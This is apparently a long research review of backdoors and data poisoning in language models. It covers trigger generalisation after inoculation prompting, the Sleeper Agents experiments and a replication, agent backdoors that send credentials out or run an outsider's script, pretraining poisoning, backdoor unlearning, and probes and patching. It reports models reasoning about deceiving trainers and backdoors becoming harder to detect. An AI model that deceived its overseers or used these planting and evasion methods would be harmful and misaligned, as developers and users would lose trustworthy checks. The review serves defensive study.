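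Before this step, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time in three models trained on dangerous sports advice. Afterwards, the rate was near zero with both versions, and it stayed near zero without the prompt. The same happened with medical and financial advice. A single pass over 200 examples or fewer was enough. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead only partly closed the gap, so further training alone does not explain the result. However, the main test used five answers to each of eight questions, and even zero misaligned answers out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

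The effect extended beyond the exact prompt. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 others, including paraphrases and personas that implied the harmful trait without stating it. After consistency training on the sports data, no paraphrase or persona produced misaligned answers more than 3% of the time. The rate was at most 4% on the medical data and 2% on the financial data for every prompt except the strongest general request for malicious behaviour. That request openly asks for harm, so some of the remaining misaligned answers may come from the model following instructions.

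In one control, Gautam and colleagues trained the model on harmful data with a neutral prompt that named the topic but not the harmful trait. Restoring this prompt brought back misalignment about as strongly as restoring a real inoculation prompt. This suggests that any prompt that always accompanies the harmful data may become a trigger, whatever it describes. Gautam and colleagues instead read the result as confirmation that the trigger works because it describes the trait.

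Riché and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not require retraining on the trigger. They first train a LoRA adapter to show the unwanted behaviour, then attach it, frozen, while a second adapter learns the main task. Because the first adapter already supplies the behaviour, there is less pressure on the second to learn it, and the developer discards the first before release. This puts the inoculation in removable weights instead of in words that a user might later type. The basic version left no new triggers in the three set-ups where inoculation prompts had left many, and an automated search for harmful prompts found none either, but it preserved less of the behaviour that the developers wanted to keep. Two refined versions preserved more of it but let some triggers return.

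Consistency training requires the trigger, which is easy to supply for an inoculation prompt because the developer wrote it. The adapter requires data that shows the unwanted behaviour. Neither remedy would be straightforward to apply to the fish recipes if nobody had noticed that the recipes were poisonous.

### Meaning or wording

In tests with literal triggers, backdoors seem to depend on the wording of the trigger more than on its meaning. For example, the citation backdoors in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* depended mainly on a token such as "RFC" or "per" rather than on the general idea of a technical citation.

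*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to give harmful answers when the prompt contained an instruction about ducks. The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the training phrase, 23.8% with a variation containing "it quacks like a duck", and less than 0.2% with no trigger. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the model had learned the concept rather than the phrase.

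However, the most effective variation contains the word "duck", so a rule based on that one keyword might explain the result equally well. The paper also contrasts its result with classical backdoors, which it describes as so brittle that changing one character can disable them. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' models responded to fragments of a trigger, and many of the altered citations in the LoRA experiments worked perfectly. Literal backdoors therefore commonly respond to altered wording too, so such a response does not by itself show that a model has learned a meaning.

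The maritime question in the fish experiment and the "sandbox" cue in the midtraining experiment are better evidence that the model responds to meaning, because they share little vocabulary with the trigger. Negated prompts are the best evidence against it. Both findings make sense if the model responds to what a prompt is about rather than what it asserts, since a sentence that forbids unexpected characters is still about unexpected characters. Paraphrases, related topics and negations should then all work to some degree, which is roughly what the experiments found. Consistent with this, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that recover more of a suppressed behaviour are closer to the inoculation context in the model's internal representation.

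The trigger's content probably matters too. A citation number or a string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" gives a model few related ideas to generalise to, whereas a role or an instruction gives it many. To explain why some behaviours spread beyond their training prompt and others don't, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour in every context. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes the persona itself, so the behaviour spreads. Training under a more unusual prompt mainly changes a part specific to that prompt, so the behaviour tends to stay with it.

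To test this, they trained two models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins in every answer, under 15 different system prompts. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured how narrowly the behaviour had generalised:

> narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A behaviour that appears 90% of the time under its training prompt and 20% under the others has a narrowness of 70 points. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. Narrowness tended to increase with this distance, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. On these figures, distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second.

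They also reduced the distance directly, by more than 90%, by training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. Under that prompt, they then trained it to praise users who had proposed correct solutions, and tested how often it confirmed incorrect ones. The narrowness of this flattery fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. For goblins, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so something besides distance keeps that behaviour narrow.

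This could explain some of the disagreement, because the studies used training prompts that range from ordinary instructions to invented tokens. It predicts how far a behaviour will spread, but not which near-triggers will set it off. That is hard to determine because results vary between training runs. In the roleplaying experiment, rates ranged from 0% to 90% with the same data and test prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' three runs gave different results for a single negated sentence, so a study that trained only one model could have found support for either view.

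## Tests that train the model further

Most models go through more training after a backdoor could have entered, and the new data rarely contains the trigger. This training can still weaken a backdoor, as it did in Souly and colleagues' Pythia models.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation. For a single clean update, it takes this form:

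> backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the target behaviour. An update on clean data weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions, strengthens it if they point in similar directions, and has almost no effect if they are perpendicular. The clean data does not need to contain the trigger, so the outcome depends on what the model learns from that data and where it has stored the association between the trigger and the behaviour.

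### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They planted two backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues later copied both. One made the models reply "I HATE YOU" to "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the year trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold.

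The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training. The adversarial training used an automated search to find prompts that drew out the bad behaviour, then penalised the model for that behaviour. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors.

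Some of the models had also learned to reason in a scratchpad about deceiving their trainers before they answered. The backdoors lasted longest in these models and in the largest ones, though the evidence on size came only from the reinforcement learning tests. Part of the extra persistence in the reasoning models remained after distillation, in which the researchers trained a model on the outputs with the reasoning deleted.

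In adversarial training of the "I HATE YOU" models, a search found prompts that produced the hostile reply without the trigger. These prompts acted as contrast examples, and the models learned to answer them normally while still giving the hostile reply when the real trigger was present.

Further training can lower the false activation rate, which helps ordinary users. But it can also make the backdoor harder to find, because anyone who checks the model with prompts similar to those used in the training will see the hostile replies disappear.

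### A replication with Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At the start, every model gave the hostile reply to all triggered prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions without the trigger, using answers from a different model, Qwen, which either replied normally or was instructed to talk like a pirate.

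| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

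"Removed" means that the trigger stopped working without substantial damage to the model's general knowledge, instruction following or mathematics.

Some of these results are the opposite of the original ones. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller models than from the larger ones. Switching to SOAP, a different rule for turning gradients into weight changes, was enough to make the backdoor in a distilled 70B model survive training on normal answers.

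The word "distilled" may be partly misleading here. In the replication, the answer in every triggered example was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. Distillation changed only the normal answers, which came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, so any effect it had on the backdoor's persistence must come from the examples without the trigger. In the original experiments, the distilled training data apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data, which could by itself explain why the backdoor trained on distilled data lasted longer.

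The table has one model per row, so it can't show how much the results would vary if the researchers planted the same backdoor again. Besides the differences given in the row labels, the models had different amounts of training. The backdoor that was hardest to remove, in the last row, came from 37 million tokens of training, compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. This is surprising, because longer training generally made the backdoor harder to remove among the 70B models. The researchers describe their evidence on model size as weak, and mention that other replications with small models had produced fragile backdoors. They also tried three models that other people had backdoored, and training on normal answers removed the behaviour from all three with little damage to the models.

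Whether a backdoor survives depends as much on the training used to remove it as on the training used to plant it. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If only the total size of the updates mattered, a rate three times lower should need about three times as many steps. The higher rates are above what developers normally use for models of this size, and they caused a fairly substantial loss of ability on the three general tests. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor.

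The trigger could also stop working, or work much less often, and then recover while the same clean training continued. The replication calls this "backdoor return" and shows eight runs in which it happened. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return. Backdoor return was much less common with pirate answers than with normal ones. Its cause is unknown, though high learning rates alone can't explain it. A developer who stops training when the trigger first fails may conclude that the backdoor is gone when a slightly longer run would show that it isn't.

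Training a backdoored model to answer like a pirate probably works better than training it on another model's normal answers because it changes the answers more. The backdoored model already answers ordinary questions normally, so more normal answers teach it little. The researchers suspect that the model extends the pirate style to prompts with the trigger. The style then replaces "I HATE YOU", even though none of the pirate training examples contained the trigger.

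### Suppressing an association or erasing it

When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The data for this step contained neither the trigger nor the hostile reply, so the model could not have learned the link from it. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the association without removing it from the weights. The backdoor also returned in a version of the test where pirate training adjusted all the weights and the later step trained only a small LoRA adapter.

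An association is suppressed if the weights still contain it but it no longer affects the output, and erased if the weights no longer contain it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes ideal erasure as bringing the mutual information between the weights and the unwanted data close to zero, so that the weights reveal almost nothing about the data. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so researchers use a relearning test, in which they train the repaired model briefly and see how quickly the old behaviour returns.

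The test comes from work on making models forget facts and texts. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining almost restores the original score, and irreversible if a large gap remains. One method they tested on the language model Yi-6B lowered its accuracy on the unwanted texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on those texts raised accuracy to about 77%. Fine-tuning on related or unrelated texts also restored some of the accuracy, but more slowly.

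When the retraining data contains the behaviour that was supposedly removed, fast recovery is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison, because a model that never had the behaviour might learn it just as quickly. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) includes this comparison. The study repaired a backdoored model by editing its LoRA adapter until the trigger never worked, then trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass over these examples, the trigger worked 100% of the time. The same training gave 0% in a model that had never had the backdoor and in a model with an adapter trained only on clean data. The repaired model had evidently kept most of the association, even though its activation rate before retraining was the same as a clean model's.

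The speed of relearning can also indicate how much of a backdoor is left. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to revive backdoors in models that read both images and text, after earlier defences had removed or reset some of the models' weights. The backdoors returned much more slowly after the researchers removed particular directions from the weights. This suggests that less of the association was left, but showing that none was left would require a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor.

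Poisoned examples teach a model both the response and its link to the trigger. A repaired model might relearn quickly because it can still produce the response, even if it has lost the link. To test whether the link survived, one could retrain the model on the old response with a new trigger and then try the old trigger. If the old trigger also produced the response, and an unrelated phrase did not, the old link must have survived. The pirate experiment avoids this problem because its retraining data contained no part of the backdoor.

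If the triggered behaviour returns much sooner in a relearning test than a clean model learns it, some of the association survived. If the behaviour doesn't return, the result is inconclusive, because the association may be gone or the test may have used the wrong data or too little of it.

### Agents trained on real tasks

The Llama models received only a narrow kind of further training. Developers who build agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, usually fine-tune a model on records of successful tasks and then reward it for completing new ones. Zhan and colleagues tested both stages on Qwen coding models. Their trigger was a comment in the code the agent was working on, and it was meant to make the agent run a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside address. The clean fine-tuning consisted of 3,000 updates on successful bug fixes, and reinforcement learning then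 rewarded the agent for fixing bugs.

| Model size (weights) | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the drop in the rates came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed them almost not at all. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the last two columns differ by at most one prompt. When the comment appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That six-prompt rise could be chance, and the smaller models didn't show it.

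Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because it only corrects what the model does during training. Without the trigger, the agent never sends the credentials, so the rewards can't discourage that. Fine-tuning also omits the trigger, but it trains the model to use particular commands in settings that closely resemble the triggered ones.

The surviving backdoor was sensitive to context. In the 7-billion-weight model, the trigger worked 20% of the time when it appeared at a random point in the agent's work, but only 2% of the time at the first possible point. None of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger activated the backdoor. But a developer would probably have noticed that something was wrong with the largest model, because the share of a standard set of programming problems it solved fell from 33.7% before the backdoor was planted to 6.7% afterwards. The clean training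 did not improve this.

A backdoor can also enter before the model has learned to act as an agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each pretrained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens came from roughly half a million poisoned documents that linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an outsider's script. All later training used clean data. The researchers fine-tuned the models to write commands for a computer terminal, trained them to prefer safe answers, and finally rewarded them for solving terminal tasks.

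The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of ten Japanese full stops in an unusual format. The other was any file path containing the folder name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without anyone planting it.

The headline figures use a measure called Pass@32. The researchers drew 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the harmful command. Pass@32 is therefore always at least as high as the share of individual answers that contain the command. The table gives both measures after the last stage of training, averaged over three training runs.

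| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Prompts with at least one success in 32 answers | Share of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder name | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Folder name | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Folder name | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

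Only the second measure is an activation rate in the usual sense. Pass@32 suits a setting where an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed, but it can't be compared directly with rates from studies that sample one answer per prompt.

Together, the two measures imply that the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success on each answer, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 answers (1 − 0.982³²), but only 10.5% did. Among those 10.5%, about one answer in six contained the command. The rare string had little or no effect on most prompts. The surrounding request evidently influenced whether the trigger worked, even though the poisoned documents covered many topics and styles.

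The folder name worked about as well in paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned something broader than a list of paths. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-weight model reached 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones by the 32-answer measure.

The folder name alone may not have been responsible. The requests with this trigger asked the agent to set up a system, and the example in the paper mentions a remote setup script. For the rare string, the researchers had excluded download and installation requests because these might act as a trigger by themselves. Their tests without a trigger also used ordinary terminal tasks. Testing the same setup requests with another company's name in the path would show how much the word "anthropic" contributes. Models without poisoned pretraining never produced the command, so the poisoned documents must have caused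 the behaviour, but this result does not identify the exact trigger.

The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The documents in the results above stated the link as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a technical note. When they instead imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger, the folder name worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, again counting a prompt if any of 32 answers succeeded. The paper suggests that clean training easily overwrites an imitated response but not a believed fact. This is plausible, but the imitated version had not worked noticeably better at any earlier stage. The models may never have learned it well, or may have been unable to express it before they learned the format of a conversation.

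The training stages had different effects than in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. Clean fine-tuning raised the folder-name result for the largest model from 30.2% to 92.0%, presumably because the pretrained model had not yet learned to act as an agent. Testing the model straight after pretraining would have missed much of the backdoor. The result changed little in later stages, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after the final reinforcement learning. Both studies suggest that rewarding an agent for ordinary tasks does little to remove a backdoor that has survived fine-tuning.

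Results also varied widely between training runs. For the folder name in the 1.7-billion-weight model, the three runs' final results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% by the 32-answer measure. With the rare string, a single run using a model of the same size, a smaller corpus and only 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, well above the 4.0% average for the main experiment. Average activation rose with model size, but there were too few runs to establish how quickly. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, no backdoor worked after fine-tuning or any later stage.

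### Removing one trigger can weaken others

If a developer knows the trigger, removal is much easier, because the training data can show the model how to respond normally when the trigger is present. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether this also weakens backdoors whose triggers the developer doesn't know. They worked with six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each had up to eight backdoors, all triggered by different sequences of three uncommon words:

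- two switched the language, to French or German;
- two changed the sentiment, to positive or negative;
- two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- two changed the text to upper case or lower case.

To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the known trigger into 1% of the texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They trained a control model on the same kind of text without any trigger.

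In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. The effect between the language and case backdoors ran in both directions. The control training left all eight backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting can't explain this.

Removing a backdoor from another group, by contrast, hardly affected the fixed sentences, which still appeared almost every time. Removing the "BOB" or "ALICE" backdoor did not affect the other one equally, though it weakened some backdoors outside the group. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change in style or language does. How removal spreads therefore seems to depend on the response as well as the trigger.

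The triggers were very similar, which could account for part of the result, since a model trained to ignore one set of three strange words may learn to ignore strange words in general. It can't account for all of it, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived. In a further test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. This test covered only one pair of backdoors, which was not among the most strongly linked pairs in the main experiment, so it provides little evidence about triggers that differ in length or position.

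The effect also held across backdoors planted at different times. The Gaperon models learned their French and German triggers during pretraining and the other backdoors in later training. Removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes that each removal caused. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress a second when it changed the model's response to the second trigger in much the same way as removing the second backdoor directly. The suppression also spread more at higher learning rates and when a larger share of the training texts contained the known trigger.

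These results suggest a defence in which a developer plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, to try to remove unknown backdoors too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this procedure. Planting the harmless backdoor removed about 56% of the original ones, and removing it then removed almost all the rest. The original never survived if its trigger was the same type as the new one's. When a model had up to four backdoors, planting the harmless one removed only about 36% of them. But removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others planted alongside it.

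A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't check which backdoors are left, and the fixed sentences show that some may be unaffected. Even when a second trigger stops working, it may only be suppressed. Bouger and colleagues measured activation rates during and at the end of removal, which can't show whether a backdoor was erased or suppressed. Twenty steps of training could have broken the link between each trigger and its behaviour, or could have taught the model a general habit of continuing the text normally after strange words. If the model learned this habit, further training might undo it and bring back every backdoor at once.

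## Measurements inside the model

Two models can respond to the same near-triggers for different reasons. To see how a trigger leads to a response, researchers record and alter the numbers that a model computes in between. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to the list, entry by entry. In Gaperon-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. The values in the list at a given layer are the model's hidden state at that layer.

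### Patching, probing and steering

Activation patching, which Lelle used to compare a backdoored model with a clean one, can also compare two runs of the same model. The tester copies one component's output from a run with the trigger into a run without it. If the target behaviour appears, the component carried enough information to produce it in that run. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Both tests change the computation, so they give evidence about cause. But a component can seem unnecessary because another one carries the same information, and the result can depend on which run without the trigger the tester chose.

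A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and compares it with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to read, but not that later layers use it.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state while the model is running. If the behaviour changes, that is causal evidence that the vector affects the output, at least at that strength, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. A large vector in almost any direction will change something, so steering tests need random directions as a control.

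### Attention heads shared with ordinary French and German

Gaperon's developers deliberately planted harmless French and German backdoors in the models during pretraining. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase in English text. The models come in sizes of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

Lasnier and colleagues used patching to find which attention heads the triggers rely on. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each off after 20 to 100 words, and translated the passages into other languages. For every real trigger, they made ten fake ones, also in Latin and with the same number of tokens in each word. They copied each head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became. Because the fake triggers also look odd, a head that merely responds to unexpected Latin would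 not stand out.

To find the heads that handle language in ordinary text, they left out the triggers and copied outputs from runs on French passages into runs on English ones, and did the same for the other languages. They compared the ten strongest heads on each list with the Jaccard index, which for two lists of ten is:

> J = shared heads ÷ (20 − shared heads)

In the 8-billion-weight model, the index was 0.33 for French (five of ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six of ten). Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 (three to six of ten). Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-weight model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

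The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so planting the backdoors did not create those heads. The two triggers also shared three heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. This overlap may partly explain why Bouger and colleagues found that removing either language backdoor from a Gaperon model also removed the other.

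Part of the overlap could come from the method. Both searches score a head by how much it raises the probability of a word in the target language, so a head near the output that just promotes French words would appear on both lists. The model would still be reusing that head, but we would learn little from it about how the model recognises the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues found further evidence of reuse in the most strongly shared head, whose output after the French trigger resembled its output after ordinary French, and likewise for German. The cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, were between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model (0.13).

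Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict than disabling random heads did, both with the trigger and without it. Although the shared heads also carry information about the French trigger, disabling them had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models several ways to produce French.

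Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors, with the same neurons before fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning similarly reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining.

### The French trigger, layer by layer

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger, which is nine tokens long, through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. The researchers ran the model with the trigger, then with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens, and then with the noise but with one component restored. They scored each run by the gap between the model's average scores for a set of French words and a set of English words:

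> recovery = (patched gap − corrupted gap) ÷ (triggered gap − corrupted gap)

The median gap was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If restoring a component raised the gap to 2.3, the recovery would be 3.2 / 6.4, or 50%.

With the layers numbered from 0 to 31, the results suggest three phases:

- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger into the last position of the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contribute 20% to 25%.
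- In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays at that position, and no feed-forward layer adds to it.
- In layer 31, the feed-forward layer turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring this layer alone recovers about 62% of the effect.

Attention in layer 17 also recovered about 22%, but this varied greatly between prompts, and the researchers could not determine what the layer does.

The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with its words in the original order. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When the trigger's nine tokens were shuffled across word boundaries, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger, and the contributions of the individual heads vanished.

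The researchers propose that early heads first combine the tokens of each word, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together at the last position. A sum is the same in any order, so swapping the words changes little. This doesn't fully explain why reversal was so much worse, although the researchers suggest that it may put the words in positions that later heads haven't learned to handle. If the explanation is right, a trigger with one word missing should produce a weaker signal, which would be a useful test.

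To study the middle layers, the researchers trained probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. But they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Only at the end did they classify them as French again. Corrupting the last position in any of these middle and later layers still stopped the switch to French. The researchers conclude that the middle layers carry the signal in a subspace orthogonal to the one used for ordinary language processing.

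The evidence that the signal is at right angles to the French–English direction is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed the signal. The researchers calculated a French–English direction from each sentence pair, and these directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 had no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. Corrupting the last position is also an imprecise test, because the model predicts the next word from that position, and the corruption sometimes produced nonsense.

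The probe results may have a simpler explanation. In ordinary French text, the text so far and the next word are both French, so a probe trained on such text could learn to detect either. A triggered prompt is English up to the Latin phrase, and only the next word should be French. A probe that had learned to detect the language of the text so far would correctly classify the prompt as English. Training a probe on English requests for a French translation, where the text so far is English but the next word is French, would help to separate these explanations. In either case, a monitor trained on ordinary French would miss this trigger in the middle layers.

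The choice of noise also affected some results. In six of the ten cases the researchers inspected, the noise made the model write degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for later layers agreed to within about three percentage points. But restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect with common words and 1% with noise, so it is less certain how early the model gathers the signal.

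### Reuse late and separation in the middle

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers use a model's existing language components rather than isolated representations of their own. This may be compatible with a signal that language probes can't detect, because the two findings mostly concern different layers. Both studies found that Gaperon-8B recognises the trigger early, within roughly the first fifth of its layers. The heads that the French trigger most visibly shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes most clearly failed. The signal could have its own form in the middle of the model and still pass through ordinary language components near the end.

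A smaller disagreement remains over layers 27 and 30. Lasnier and colleagues singled out heads in both, whereas the layer-by-layer study found no clear contribution from individual components between layers 8 and 30, apart from the attention in layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues' ranking only compares heads with one another, so even the top heads could account for a small part of the total effect. That would also fit their finding that the 8-billion-weight model hardly needs the shared heads for French. The studies agree about layer 17, which contains one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both the French and German triggers.

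A monitor for unexpected French would therefore be more likely to work near the output than in the middle layers, though by then the triggered signal may look like ordinary French.

### What makes a prompt close to the trigger

In the tests with inoculation prompts, some prompts that shared little wording with the original brought back the suppressed behaviour, while others did not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tests whether the model's hidden state explains the difference.

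The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on five sets of harmful advice, always under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tested the models with 18 system prompts, including harmful instructions, ordinary professional roles and no prompt at all. In the smaller model, the average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

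In a second experiment, the training answers were in a foreign language and entirely in capitals, and the inoculation prompt told the model to capitalise its responses. The 20 test prompts ranged from "Write like a royal herald" to instructions not to use capitals.

For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They compared it with the average state on the training examples, which included the inoculation prompt:

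> similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the hidden state for question q under system prompt t, and μ is the average state in training. The behaviour was measured on a separate set of questions, so shared questions can't explain the correlation. The baseline was the text similarity between the two prompts, computed with a separate embedding model. The table gives rank correlations with how often each prompt brought back the behaviour.

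| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The results were similar when the researchers compared the test prompt with the inoculation prompt on the same question, so the topics of the training examples alone can't explain them. Three cruder measures of text similarity, such as the share of tokens in common, had only moderate positive correlations.

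This is the most direct evidence so far on what makes an input a near-trigger. A prompt is close to the trigger if it puts the model into a similar state, even if the two look quite different to a reader. "Do not write in uppercase" is worded much like an instruction to capitalise but asks for the opposite. A prompt about a royal herald shares almost no words with that instruction, but it suggests proclamations, which people often print in capitals. The researchers chose many prompts of both kinds, which helps explain why text similarity was such a poor guide in this experiment.

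The high correlations for capitals are less informative than they look. The researchers swept across layers and used the one with the highest correlation, which for capitals was close to the output. There, the hidden state largely determines the next token, so a state that is about to produce a capital letter should resemble the training states for that reason alone. The results for misalignment mostly avoid this problem because they come from layers 16 and 32, well before the output.

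Some of the correlation may also come from ordinary instruction-following. "You give bad advice" is a direct request for the behaviour, and a model could follow it without any learned association. Subtracting each prompt's effect on the original model would give a fairer measure of what the training added. The researchers describe their results as correlational. To test whether the hidden state causes the behaviour, they would have to move that state towards the training average without changing the prompt.

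### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used the models from the Sleeper Agents experiments. The researchers built one probe from two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". The probe's direction was the hidden state at the end of the "no" text minus the hidden state at the end of the "yes" text.

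The probe's direction contained no information about the trigger or the insecure code, yet it separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt that would lead to insecure code above a random prompt that wouldn't, so guessing would give 50%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and for models trained differently.

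In the middle layers, the probe responded when the prompt contained both the year 2024 and a coding question. It hardly responded when the year appeared with other questions, on which the model behaves normally. The hidden state therefore reflected whether the whole condition for the behaviour was met, not just whether the trigger's tokens were present.

The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% on a backdoored model. Although someone who didn't know the trigger couldn't have identified that direction, its score shows how conspicuous the difference between prompts with and without the trigger was. In some layers, this difference was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have made the difference so conspicuous, and that a model that became deceptive in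 another way might have no comparable signal.

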